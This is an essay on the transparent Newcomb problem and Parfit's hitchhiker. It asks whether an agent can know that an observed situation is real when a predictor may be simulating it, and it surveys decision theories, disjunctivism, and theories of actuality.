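# Can an agent know that what it observes is really happening, and what does its response mean if it never happens?

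## The two questions and the cases that raise them

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the usual version, in which an agent faces a see-through box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor is a process that forecasts an agent's response and acts on the forecast. In this case, it has already put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) stresses that the predictor must finish before the agent starts to think, since earlier thinking could influence the forecast by ordinary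 causal means.

Making the opaque box transparent creates a different puzzle, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit to Drescher (2006). Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only B on seeing it full, and otherwise B is empty. The agent looks at both boxes and then chooses. Suppose for now that the predictor never errs.

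A policy is a rule that assigns a response to every observation the agent could receive. The agent can see a full B or an empty B, and it has two possible responses to each, so there are four policies.

| Policy | On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | What the agent sees | What the agent gets | Average against a 99% predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | takes B | takes B | B full | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
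| Matching | takes B | takes both | B full | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Contrary | takes both | takes B | B empty | $0 | $10,010 |
| Always both | takes both | takes both | B empty | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The predictor forecasts that the always-both agent would take both boxes on seeing B full, so it leaves B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The contrary agent also finds B empty, for the same reason. With a perfect predictor, then, no agent that would take both boxes on seeing B full ever sees it full, so every agent that does see B full takes B alone.

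The last column of the table is for a predictor that correctly forecasts the response to a full box 99% of the time. Against that predictor, the always-both agent meets a full box about once in a hundred tries and collects $1,001,000 when it does. Arbital's online reference entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* uses a fallible predictor to avoid the "distracting problem" of reasoning from a visible impossibility, which a perfect predictor would raise. This report keeps the perfect predictor because that problem is the interesting part for its subject.

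Whether the predictor can follow its rule depends on how the rule is worded. Suppose it had to fill B exactly when the agent will in fact take B alone. The contrary agent makes that impossible, because it takes both boxes if B is full and only B if B is empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that the contrary policy equally falsifies a purely statistical claim that B is full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes it alone and empty in 99% of the cases where the agent takes both, so the difficulty isn't fundamentally about causation. The difficulty goes away if the predictor forecasts the agent's response to one specific observation, a full B. The contrary agent would respond by taking both boxes, so the predictor leaves B empty. The agent then takes B alone and gets nothing, but the forecast was still correct because it concerned only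 what the agent would do with a full box.

### What the full box leaves open

An agent sees $1,000,000 in box B and hasn't yet decided what to do. The predictor had to find out what the agent does when it sees a full box, and one way to do that is to run the agent's decision process on a description of a full box. In that run, the process receives the same information and goes through the same steps, even if there is no million dollars anywhere. The question is whether seeing a full box shows that it is full, as most people would say it does.

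The always-both agent raises another question. It never sees B full, yet B is empty because of how it would respond if it did, and this costs it $999,000. What is that response if it never happens? If there is no such response, it is hard to say what the predictor got right.

Both questions came up in the comments under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One participant argued that an agent cannot conclude that something is happening just from seeing it happen. Another replied that whatever happens to an agent is "real by definition", and wrote of an event that never occurs, "My response to it is nothing." The participants answered the two questions together, but they are separable. Someone could think that seeing a full box settles that the box is full, and also that the always-both agent has a definite response to something it never sees.

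Much of the exchange was about the word "impossible". One participant used it for anything that does not happen given what the agent actually does, so that when someone picks $10 over $5, taking the $5 counts as impossible. The other objected, with some justification, that this contradicts all ordinary usage. Two narrower terms avoid this dispute. An *observation* is the information an agent receives, whether or not it is true. A *situation* is the state of the world that the observation represents. For example, "B looks full" describes an observation, and B being full is a situation. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, another LessWrong post, depends on this distinction. If the predictor is perfect, nobody can place an agent that always takes both boxes in front of a full box, but the predictor can give that agent's decision process an input that represents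 one.

An observation is *non-actual* when the agent never receives it. A situation is *inconsistent*, for a particular agent, when the agent's own response to it would prevent it from arising. For the always-both agent, a full B is an inconsistent situation. An observation can also be non-actual without the situation being inconsistent. The always-B agent never sees an empty B, but its response to an empty box plays no part in keeping the box full. Nate Soares explains why inconsistent situations matter, even though the real world never contains one, in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A predictor making a forecast does not yet know which situations are inconsistent, so it has to imagine the agent in all sorts of situations, and what the agent would do in them determines how the predictor actually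 treats it.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

An older story without boxes has the same structure. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises a large reward for a ride home, payable on arrival. Parfit supposes that he never does what he believes will be worse for him, and that he cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he would not pay. Because he knows this when he makes the promise, the stranger can tell that he is lying, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

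Parfit considers the reply that he could simply decide, there by the road, to keep his promise. He rejects it because he cannot decide to do something that he knows he will not do. He would need a different disposition, that of a trustworthy person.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a later version with higher stakes. The traveller is dying, the driver's price is $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Death is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. They call paying the driver "precisely equivalent" to taking box B alone in the transparent Newcomb problem. Reaching the city corresponds to seeing B full, and paying the $1,000 corresponds to leaving box A behind. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) draws the same parallel between the agent facing two full boxes and the agent who has reached town.

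The match is not quite complete, though the difference matters little. An agent who finds box B empty still has a choice to make, whereas a traveller left in the desert has none, so the hitchhiker has two policies (pay or refuse on arrival) instead of four. If the driver predicts perfectly, a traveller who would refuse never sees the cash machine. The driver leaves because the traveller would refuse, even though the refusal never happens.

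The story is useful alongside the boxes because the driver doesn't need to run a copy of the traveller. In Parfit's version, the driver is a stranger who notices a blush. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, reproduced in the LessWrong wiki's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver is Paul Ekman, whom the story describes as extremely good at reading tiny facial expressions. Both drivers work out what the traveller would do in the city from evidence available in the desert.

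### Four ways an observation can come into it

People who discuss these problems tend to slide between several cases that need keeping apart.

The observation may be actual. An always-B agent stands in front of box B, the box contains $1,000,000, and the agent sees it.

The observation may be an input to a simulation, meaning a run of the agent's decision process on an input that someone else supplies. To predict what the always-both agent will do, a predictor runs the agent's program on the input "B is full", gets the output "take both", and leaves the real box empty. A reader commenting on the post about the erasure framing wrote a small program containing both agent and predictor to show that taking both boxes is a consistent outcome in this set-up. The post's author did not dispute the program, but they disagreed about whether it captured the problem as people usually state it, in which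 "you see a full box" seems to mean you and not a simulation of you.

Someone may work out how an agent would respond to an observation without simulating the agent. The driver in the desert does this when he or she infers from the traveller's blush that the traveller would refuse to pay at the cash machine. No process receives the sight of the cash machine as input.

Finally, it may be that nothing ever considers the observation. The example in the thread under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* is a program f that takes any text as input and returns 0 or 1. Nobody in any plausible history of the world ever runs f on the text "green sky". The participant who proposed the example stipulated that f is a *pure total function*, a procedure whose output depends only on its input and which gives an output for every input. On that participant's view f("green sky") is 0, say, and not 1 and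 not nothing, whether or not anyone ever runs it. (Strictly, a person who names "green sky" has already begun to consider it. But there are infinitely many texts, and nobody will ever name most of them.)

The transparent Newcomb problem contains a less obvious example. The always-B and matching policies differ only in what the agent does with an empty box. Neither agent ever sees one, and the perfect predictor doesn't need to ask what the agent would do with it. The table still lists two different responses.

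An answer that works for one of these cases may not work for another. If an agent doubts that a full box is full because a predictor might be running a simulation, that reason doesn't obviously apply to a traveller whose driver only reads faces. And if a predictor's forecast is what makes an unmade response definite, then f("green sky") has no definite value, because nobody forecasts it.

### What the decision theories recommend

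*Causal decision theory* is the view that an agent should choose the act that will cause the best results. The contents of B are visible and already fixed, so taking A as well adds $1,000 and changes nothing else. The causal decision theorist therefore takes both boxes. The same reasoning leads the traveller to refuse to pay after reaching the city.

*Evidential decision theory* is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about results. In the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, this favours taking one box, which is strong evidence that the million is inside. In the transparent version, the agent already sees what B holds, so it learns nothing more about B from its act and takes both boxes. Followers of either theory will therefore find B empty in this version.

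*Updateless decision theory* is the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before any observation came in. It began with Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which describes an agent as a program S that receives a string X, representing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The program does not explicitly update its probabilities on X. McAllister (2011) writes the rule as a calculation over every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs:

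EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The sum is over the possible courses of events E. M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is how good E would be. Before any input arrives, the agent finds the mapping f\* with the highest total, and on receiving X it returns f\*(X). With a perfect predictor, each policy in the transparent Newcomb problem leads to a single course of events, so EU in dollars is the amount the agent gets. Always B and matching both get $1,000,000. With a 99% predictor, the EU of matching is $10 higher. Either way, the agent that sees B full takes B alone.

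Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, the view that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. It too recommends taking B alone, even when the agent is certain that B is full, and it recommends paying the driver. They prefer a version in which the agent chooses among whole policies instead of single acts.

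Both sides agree that agents who take only B end up richer. The standard reply from causal decision theorists is that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality, and that one-boxers' wealth does not make one-boxing rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this reply for the opaque version.

The first question is whether observing an event shows that it is real. Some hold that whoever sees an event can know that it is happening. Others hold that the observer might be a simulation inside a predictor, and a few of them see this as a reason to take one box. Another view treats the observation as an input to a procedure, and receiving that input does not guarantee that the event occurs. The second question is what an agent's response to an event means if the event never happens. Some say that there is no such response. Others identify it with the output of a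 function or with a disposition the agent has now. Game theorists write down a move for every point in a game, including points that play never reaches.

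## The view that whoever sees an event can know that it is happening

Most people would say that someone who looks into a transparent box and sees $1,000,000 knows that the money is there. Said Achmiz defended roughly this view against Vladimir Nesov in the thread under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*. Achmiz held that whatever happens to an agent is real by definition, and that if a thing isn't happening, the agent isn't seeing it happen.

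Both claims sound obviously true, but they imply different things. The claim about seeing implies that the event itself is happening, since nobody can see a full box unless the box is full. The claim about what happens to an agent implies only that something is happening. An agent that wants to know whether box B contains money needs the claim about seeing, which is harder to apply.

Achmiz didn't think that agents are infallible. Another commenter, philh, described a program that plays tit for tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. The program copies its opponent's previous move. Someone lies to it by starting it up with a record of 100 rounds in which it always defected and its opponent always cooperated, which no tit-for-tat player could have produced. Philh concluded that the program can observe a history that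 could not have happened. Achmiz replied that the program observes only that it is in a scenario where the history apparently happened, and that it really is in one. Achmiz also conceded that an agent that never questioned what it seems to observe would be easy to fool.

This reply keeps the rule that seeing an event implies it is happening, but only by narrowing what counts as something the program sees. By the same reasoning, an agent in front of box B could be certain that it is in a scenario where B appears to be full, even though B might still be empty. Anyone who wants to conclude that B contains the money has to explain how the agent can infer this from B's appearance.

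### Moore's hands

Achmiz is right about the verb. Philosophers call "see that" *factive*, meaning nobody can see that B is full unless B is full. "She saw that the box was full, but it was empty" is a contradiction. Changing "saw" to "believed" removes the contradiction. When Macbeth has a vision of a dagger, he only seems to see one, because no dagger is there.

The inference from "I see that B is full" to "B is full" is valid. But a process that has received only a description of a full box would make the same inference from a false premise. The meaning of "see" doesn't help an agent work out whether it is seeing or only seeming to see.

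G. E. Moore thought that a person can know that something is in front of them without being able to prove it. In a 1939 lecture, *Proof of an External World*, he held up his hands, said that here was one hand and here was another, and concluded that external things exist. He considered this a good proof because he knew the premises were true, and the conclusion followed from them and differed from them. He admitted that he couldn't prove that the hands were there. To do that, he would have had to prove that he wasn't dreaming, and he couldn't state all his evidence that he was awake, though he considered it conclusive.

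Moore gave a reason for this reply elsewhere, so it isn't simply a refusal to argue. He was more certain that he knew there was a pencil in front of him than that all of the sceptic's premises were true, and he therefore thought it more reasonable to reject a premise than to deny that he knew the pencil was there. An agent in front of box B can reason in the same way. If a theory of evidence implies that the agent doesn't know the box is full, then on this reasoning the agent should reject the theory rather than deny that it knows.

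I think this is a strong reply to a sceptic whose only point is that anyone might be dreaming. It is weaker when the details of the case give the agent a reason to doubt what it sees. If somebody told Moore that half the visitors to his lecture hall see projected hands in place of their own, he could no longer treat the existence of his hands as the thing he was most certain of. An agent in the transparent Newcomb problem is in a similar position if it knows that the predictor may have simulated it.

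### Are seeing and seeming to see the same state?

*Disjunctivism* is the view that a true perception and a matching illusion are different states, even if the person who has one can't tell it from the other. The name comes from its "either ... or" description of experience. When a box looks full to someone, either they see that it is full or it merely looks that way. John McDowell set out a version of this view in *Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge* (1982), where he argued against the idea that someone who sees something and someone under an illusion share a "highest common factor", an inner appearance that is all the evidence either of them has. Duncan Pritchard developed this point about evidence in *Epistemological Disjunctivism* (2012). On his account, someone who sees in good conditions that a box is full has a reason for believing it that guarantees its truth, namely that they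 see that it is full, and they can recognise by reflection that they have this reason.

The main argument on the other side is that the two states supply the same evidence. Applied to the boxes, it goes like this:

1. From the inside, nothing distinguishes the state of an agent facing a full B from the state of a process that receives only a description of a full B.
2. If nothing distinguishes two states from the inside, they supply the same evidence.
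3. The process's evidence doesn't guarantee that B is full, since B may be empty.
4. So the agent's evidence doesn't guarantee it either.

Disjunctivists reject step 2. They hold that the agent's evidence includes the fact that it sees the full box, while the process's evidence includes no such fact. They also deny that the process's ignorance is evidence about what the agent can know. Very drunk people often can't tell that they are drunk, but it doesn't follow that sober people can't tell that they are sober. Bernard Williams similarly argued that someone awake may be able to tell that they are awake, even though a dreamer can't tell that they are dreaming.

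This seems right, but Stewart Cohen raised a problem for it in the 1980s. Suppose two people have had exactly matching experiences all their lives and have reasoned equally carefully, but a demon has been deceiving one of them. Most people feel that their beliefs are equally justified. A disjunctivist has to say that the demon's victim is blameless but has weaker grounds, so how good a person's grounds are depends partly on luck. Disjunctivists usually accept this. On almost any view, whether a person has knowledge depends partly on luck, since the victim's beliefs are false. The remaining disagreement is about whether how good a person's grounds are does too.

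Pritchard's own view includes a different limit that matters more for the boxes. He distinguishes a mere possibility of error from one that somebody has given the agent a reason to take seriously. A visitor to a zoo can know that the animal in the pen is a zebra without being able to tell a zebra from a cleverly painted mule by sight. But if a keeper mentions that the zoo has been painting mules, the visitor needs some further reason to think that this animal is a zebra, and saying "I can see that it is" is not enough.

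How plausible the view is therefore depends on what the agent knows about the predictor. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver predicts by reading the traveller's face. Nobody has ever shown the traveller a simulated cash machine, so a traveller who sees one in the city is as entitled as any other observer to say that it is there. But an agent that knows the predictor runs the agent's decision process on a description of a full box has a reason to doubt what it sees, like someone who has heard the keeper's remark.

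Even if the agent knows that B is full, it can't make its choice depend on that knowledge. An accurate simulation goes through the same steps as the agent, including the step from "I see that it is full" to "it is full", and gives the same output. The agent therefore can't follow the rule "take both boxes if you see a full B, and B alone if you only seem to". A disjunctivist can accept this, because their claim was about what the agent knows.

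A more recent LessWrong post, *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, proposes consciousness as a difference that the agent can check. Its author claims to know that they are not a simulated algorithm because they are conscious and the algorithm, by stipulation, isn't. One commenter replied that if an agent can notice that it is conscious and the simulation isn't, then the two differ in a way that affects their decisions, so the simulation is a poor predictor.

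The post's author could answer that the simulation produces the words "I am conscious, so I am not a simulation" without being conscious of anything. The prediction would still be accurate, and the author's claim to knowledge would stand because, as the disjunctivist argues, a conscious being has evidence that the unconscious process lacks. But this answer depends entirely on stipulating that the simulation is unconscious. If the simulation might be conscious as well, which is at least not obviously impossible for a detailed copy of a person, then an agent can't tell which of the two it is from the fact that it is conscious.

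### Could someone doubt that they are actual?

So far the sceptic has granted that the agent exists and has asked only about the box. The sceptic can also ask how the agent knows that it is actual, and not a merely possible agent in a situation that never occurs. The question sounds absurd, and David Lewis based an argument on its absurdity in *Anselm and Actuality* (1970).

Lewis was discussing a version of the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the idea of a being than which nothing greater can be conceived. This version needed the actual world to be special in a way that other possible worlds are not. Lewis asked how anybody could then know that they live in the actual world, since any feature of our world we point to also belongs to some other possible world. Unactualised grass is just as green, he wrote, and "some unactualized philosophers are no less sure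 they are actual." If actuality were a special property of one world, our evidence for having it would be no better than those philosophers' evidence, and we wouldn't know that we are actual, but of course we do know it.

Lewis concluded that "actual" is an *indexical*, a word like "here", "now" or "I" whose reference depends on who uses it and where. In any world, "the actual world" refers to that world. "I am actual" is therefore true whenever anyone says it, just as "I am here" is, which leaves the speaker nothing to doubt. Lewis held that "all worlds are actual" is still false in every world, for the same reason that "all times are present" is always false even though "this time is present" is true whenever someone says it.

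The argument relies on Lewis's view, which few philosophers share, that other possible worlds exist in the same sense as ours and contain real people, some of whom have exactly our evidence. Parsons (2013), in *Might I have been non-actual?*, points out that the worry depends on those people existing. Everybody can agree that they might not have been actual, since their parents might never have met. But without Lewis's other worlds, doubting whether one *is* actual is like wondering whether one is a fictional character.

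Parsons also defends Lewis against a charge of inconsistency. Peter Forrest and others had objected that if all of Lewis's worlds exist, so do countless people deceived by demons or mad scientists, and we could never know that we are not among them. Lewis replied that this is everyone's problem, since everyone agrees that such deception is possible. *Shrugging off Sceptical Alternatives*, a 2003 blog post, explains why believers in a special property of actuality can't dismiss Lewis's argument against them in the same way. It isn't so implausible that the best possible reasoning could lead someone to a false theory of nature. But people seem to have a guarantee, before any evidence, that their own world is the actual one, and a theory that makes this a lucky guess must be mistaken somewhere.

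### Adams's alternatives

Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, agrees that a theory of actuality must leave room for our knowledge that we are actual. A theory suggested by some of Leibniz's remarks fails this test. It holds that to be actual just is to be the best of all possible worlds. Only God can survey and compare all the worlds, so if the theory were true, we would have no reason to think that ours is the actual one.

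Adams denies, however, that Lewis's theory is the only one to pass. Someone could hold that actuality is a simple property that can't be defined, and that each of us is as directly acquainted with our own actuality as with our own thoughts and sensations. Adams finds this a plausible explanation of how we know we are actual, but he rejects the theory. Every possible world has the simple property according to itself, so the theory doesn't explain the difference between being actual and being possibly actual.

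Adams himself defines the actual world in terms of truth. He calls a set of propositions a *world-story* if it contains one from every contradictory pair and its members could all be true together. To say that something happens in a possible world is to say that a world-story includes the proposition that it happens, and the actual world is the one whose story is entirely true. When Adams feels pain, he knows that he does, so he knows it is true that he feels pain. By his theory, this means that he feels pain in the actual world. He says he can tell this from feeling pain in a merely possible world because the latter consists in a proposition's belonging to a set, and nobody who understands what pain is would confuse that with being in pain.

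The reply resembles disjunctivism but is easier to defend. A disjunctivist must admit that a person under an illusion exists and is in some state that they mistake for seeing. On Adams's theory, there is no merely possible sufferer to mistake anything for pain.

Adams also objects to treating "actual" like "here". We don't ordinarily think that Henry Kissinger and the Wizard of Oz differ only in how they are related to us. Nor do we regret evils that occur in merely possible worlds, as perhaps we should if those worlds were as real as ours.

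A more technical objection concerns predictions. Adams writes down "Actually, men will land on Mars by 2100 A.D." and then writes down its denial. Many possible worlds share our whole history up to that moment and then diverge, some with a landing and some without. If the same acts of writing occur in all of them, "the world in which I am writing this" doesn't pick out a single world. If the phrase instead refers, in each world, to that world, Adams knows that each sentence will be true in some of the worlds where he writes it and false in the others, so he has no reason to assert one rather than the other. Lewis can avoid this objection by insisting that no event occurs in more than one world, so that each world contains its own writer and act of writing. Adams finds this hard to reconcile with the ordinary thought that the same event could have had a different sequel.

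### Bricker's combination

Bricker (2006), in *Absolute Actuality and the Plurality of Worlds*, accepts the premise that makes Lewis's problem hard, that there are many concrete worlds, some containing merely possible people whose evidence exactly matches ours. Unlike Lewis, he thinks actuality is absolute, meaning that whether something is actual doesn't depend on who is speaking. He therefore has to explain how he knows that he is actual when people with the same evidence are not.

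Bricker's solution is to separate the concept from the property. The concept of water is, roughly, the concept of whatever fills the rivers and lakes around here, so what it picks out depends on where the thinker lives. The property it picks out for us, being composed of H2O, isn't relative to anyone. He thinks "actual" works the same way. It is part of the concept that I am actual, and that anything of the same fundamental kind as me is actual too. Anyone who grasps the concept therefore knows trivially that they are actual, and the property can still be absolute.

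This may look like a trick, but Bricker supports it by comparing it to how we know that we are individuals and not sets. We can't answer that sets have no location, because a baseball team is plausibly a set of players, and it makes sense to ask where the team is. He also rejects several other answers, including one that appeals to weight. He concludes that we know because "I am an individual" is part of what we mean by "individual".

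According to Bricker, nobody can create a concept with "I satisfy it" built in at will. Such concepts exist only where there is a fundamental difference between kinds of thing for them to track. If people could invent them freely, this kind of knowledge would seem too easy to get. I could invent one, add that only the winner of last night's lottery satisfies it, and apparently conclude that I had won.

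Bricker gives different answers for different versions of his theory about whether a merely possible person who thinks "I am actual" is right. If actual things and merely possible things form two fundamental kinds, her word "actual" refers to her own kind and her thought is true. In the version he prefers, only actual things share a special property, so her word refers to nothing and she is deceived in thinking she knows that she is actual. He then has to explain why he isn't in the same position. He considers the idea that merely possible people have no conscious experience, which is much like the suggestion about simulations in the LessWrong post, and dismisses it as desperate. The idea implies that adding one electron to a distant, lifeless galaxy would make everyone unconscious, which would be very odd.

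He accepts what he calls *epistemic chauvinism*. On this view, one person can know something that another doesn't, even if they have the same evidence, concepts and reasoning ability, because only one of them is in the right position to know. He says he already needs this view elsewhere, because he claims to know that no contradiction is true and doesn't think a consistent, well-informed opponent undermines that knowledge.

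I find this less satisfying than the disjunctivist's version of the same asymmetry. A full box reflects light into the eyes of the person who sees it, but it has no such effect on a process that receives only a description. Bricker's actuality makes no difference to how anything looks, feels or behaves, so the knowledge has no comparable basis.

Bricker thinks that, in the strictest sense, he does not know that he isn't a brain in a vat with artificial experiences. Such a brain, if there is one, would be actual, so knowing that he is actual doesn't tell him whether anything else is as it appears.

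### Does the indexical explain the knowledge?

Lewis and Bricker rely on the idea that "I am actual" can't be false when a real speaker says it. Davis (2024), in *Actuality, indexicality, and knowledge*, argues that this doesn't explain whether or how the speaker knows it, because a sentence can be true in every context even if someone who utters it doesn't know the fact it expresses. Davis adds that the guarantee isn't unique to indexicals, since "I exist in the actual world" is also true in every context if "the actual world" is an ordinary description.

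A kidnapped passenger who wakes up in a dark room can truly say "I am here" and have no idea where that is. "B is full if and only if B is actually full" is likewise true whoever says it, and an agent can be certain of it without knowing whether there is a dollar in box B.

Davis's point shows that the harmlessness of a sentence like "I am actual" doesn't help with the question Achmiz and Nesov were arguing about. It doesn't show that anyone should doubt that they are actual. Adams's explanation of how he knows he is in pain doesn't use indexicals.

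### The imagined observer who says "I am actual"

The driver in the desert imagines the traveller arriving in the city, looking at the cash machine and saying, "I am actual, and I am really here." If the driver gives him a lift, the real traveller may later say exactly the same words. The words may seem worthless to him, since a traveller who doesn't exist would say them too.

Parsons discusses a similar case, Robert Stalnaker's claim that fictional characters are as right, from their own points of view, to affirm their reality as we are to affirm ours. Parsons agrees that *if* Sherlock Holmes existed and said "I am actual", he would be telling the truth. But on the common view that possible worlds are only representations, there is no Holmes and no point of view from which he is right. Parsons compares possible worlds to pictures in a gallery, one of which has a plaque beside it marked "actualised".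 Any other picture can include a painted plaque of its own. Such a picture is inaccurate, but nobody inside it has made a mistake.

The imagined traveller is like Holmes. The driver has represented someone as saying "I am actual", but nobody has said it, so nobody has made a mistake. The real traveller's words don't become doubtful because someone else thought of them first. On Lewis's view, there might be a real speaker in another world, but that speaker would also be telling the truth. Only Bricker's preferred version of his theory implies that someone thinks "I am actual" and is wrong.

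So the imagined observer doesn't show that the real one fails to know that he is actual, though this knowledge may be of little use to him. Suppose a predictor runs an agent's program on the input "B is full", and the program produces the sentence "I am actual" while deciding. The run takes place on a real machine in the same world as the predictor, so the sentence is true if anyone is there to mean it, even though box B is empty.

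## The view that the observer may be a simulation run by a predictor

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can know that a predictor has simulated it and exactly how the money gets into the boxes, but still not know whether it is the simulation or the real agent in front of the boxes. A *self-locating belief* is a belief about which of several observers with the same evidence one is. Several writers think such a belief should change what a causal decision theorist does in this problem.

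In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the idea to defend taking one box without supposing that a choice can affect the past. He counts as "you" anything that is good enough to predict how you will behave. He claims that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. On this view, a reliable predictor must contain a copy of the person it predicts. The person in front of the boxes can't prove that they are the real one by pinching themselves, because the copy would pinch itself too. If they might be the copy, their choice might lead the predictor to put the million in the box by ordinary cause and effect.

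The statistician Radford Neal had the same idea independently, about twenty years before he published it. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, starts by asking how the predictor manages to be so accurate, a question he thought philosophers had overlooked. He says he would otherwise find the argument for taking both boxes convincing. That argument often includes an imaginary friend who can see into both boxes and would obviously advise taking both. Neal answers that if the agent is the simulation, the friend may not be there, and that a friend who understood the situation would recommend taking one box.

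### What the doubt is worth

In the standard problem, with an opaque box, let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it isn't, taking one box gives up $1,000. The causal advantage of taking one box is therefore

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

At even odds, this comes to $500,000 − $500 = $499,500, the same figure as in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* The advantage falls to zero when s = 1,000/1,001,000, or 1 in 1,001. A causal decision theorist who sees even a 0.2% chance of being the simulation should take one box.

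The calculation assumes that the simulation wants the real agent to have the money. The simulation can't spend it, and the predictor will presumably switch the simulation off soon after it answers. If the simulation cares only about itself, its choice makes no difference to it, so the agent should choose as though it were real, and causal decision theory again favours taking both boxes. Aaronson stipulates that the goal is to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world. In his 2006 paper, Neal suggests that the agent may already have intended to give the money to charity.

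Neal went further in *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026). He doubts that a simulation could coherently be indifferent to the real participant, because a person changes from minute to minute, and anyone who cared strictly about "me" would have no reason to care about their own future either. This argument is too quick, because many people think they have a tie to their future selves that they wouldn't have to a duplicate, and a selfish person who thinks this can reject the argument without contradicting themselves. Neal also sets aside the possibility that there is no real participant and no money, though he admits it would be a major worry in reality.

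With transparent boxes, what the agent sees affects the odds that it is a simulation. Suppose that a perfect predictor simulates the agent once on the input "B is full". An agent that would respond by taking both boxes sees a full B only in the simulation. If it is sure that it would take both, it can infer from seeing the million that it is the simulation and that the real box is going to be empty. But then its choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the real box, so a causal decision theorist would abandon the plan to take both and take B alone. An agent that always takes B alone sees a full box both in the simulation and in reality. At even odds of being in either, it still prefers B alone by $499,500, so it has no reason to change its mind.

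### A predictor that is sometimes wrong

The cases so far have involved one simulation and one real choice, so even odds of being the simulation are natural. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is 75% accurate. It tosses a coin, and on heads it fills the opaque box at random, with a probability of one half. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. An agent that takes one box finds the million there three times in four and averages $750,000, while an agent that takes both finds it one time in four and averages $251,000.

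How probable it is that the agent is the simulation depends on how one answers the Sleeping Beauty problem, which has the same structure. In that problem, experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using a drug to erase her memory of the first waking. *Halfers* say that when she wakes she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake. *Thirders* say 1/3, because a third of the wakings in a long series of trials would follow heads. Here, a halfer gives tails a probability of 1/2 and splits it evenly between the simulation and the real agent, so the probability of being the simulation is 1/4. A thirder counts three equally likely positions (real after heads, real after tails, simulated after tails) and gets 1/3.

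With a million dollars at stake, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. The halfer calculates an advantage of $249,250 for taking one box, and the thirder calculates about $332,667. It does matter when the prize is smaller. If the predictor puts $2,500 in the opaque box instead, a one-boxer averages $1,875 and a two-boxer averages $1,625. The thirder's causal calculation favors one box by about $167. The halfer's favors two boxes by $125 ($750 − $625), so the halfer takes both and does worse on average.

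This happens because the agent runs one and a half times per game on average, and one and a half times the thirder's advantage is exactly the difference between the two plans' average winnings. In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved the general result that, when every relevant process is an exact copy of the agent, an agent that has thirder credences and reasons causally never has a reason to depart from the policy that was best in advance. It is unclear whether this counts in favour of thirding, because what earns the most money and what is likely to be true are different questions.

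### Three simulations and a coin

A predictor with unreliable simulations might run several and go with the majority. Neal works through a case with three simulations, in which each simulation and the real participant independently take one box with probability p. The chance that at least two of the three simulations take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real participant's average winnings are $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). These are highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, which puts p at about 0.99983. Compared with always taking one box, this gains eight cents.

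Eight cents isn't much of a reward, but the reason for it is instructive. The participant has a 1/4 chance of being the real one and a 3/4 chance of being a simulation. A simulation's choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The causal advantage of taking one box is therefore

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

If every run is certain to take one box, the other two simulations never disagree, so no single choice affects the prediction. The advantage of taking one box is then −$250, and the participant in each run would rather take both. The participant is willing to randomise only where the expression equals zero, which gives the same p as before.

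The expression is also −$250 if every run is certain to take both boxes, so a causal decision theorist who expects all its copies to take both has no reason to do anything else and leaves with $1,000. This couldn't happen with a single simulation, because the simulation's choice always determined the prediction. With three simulations, a causal decision theorist who doubts whether it is being simulated can accept a good policy, but the doubt doesn't rule out a terrible one.

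### How far the method extends

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the same approach can work for any predictor. They describe a predictor by a *dependence function* F, which takes the agent's probability p of choosing one box and returns the probability that the predictor fills the box. They first show that sampling N independent simulated choices and acting on them can produce a given F exactly when the probabilities of filling and of not filling the box can both be written as polynomials in p and 1 − p, of degree at most N, with no negative coefficients. The 75% predictor meets this condition, since it fills the box with probability ¾p + ¼(1 − p), and so does a majority vote among three simulations.

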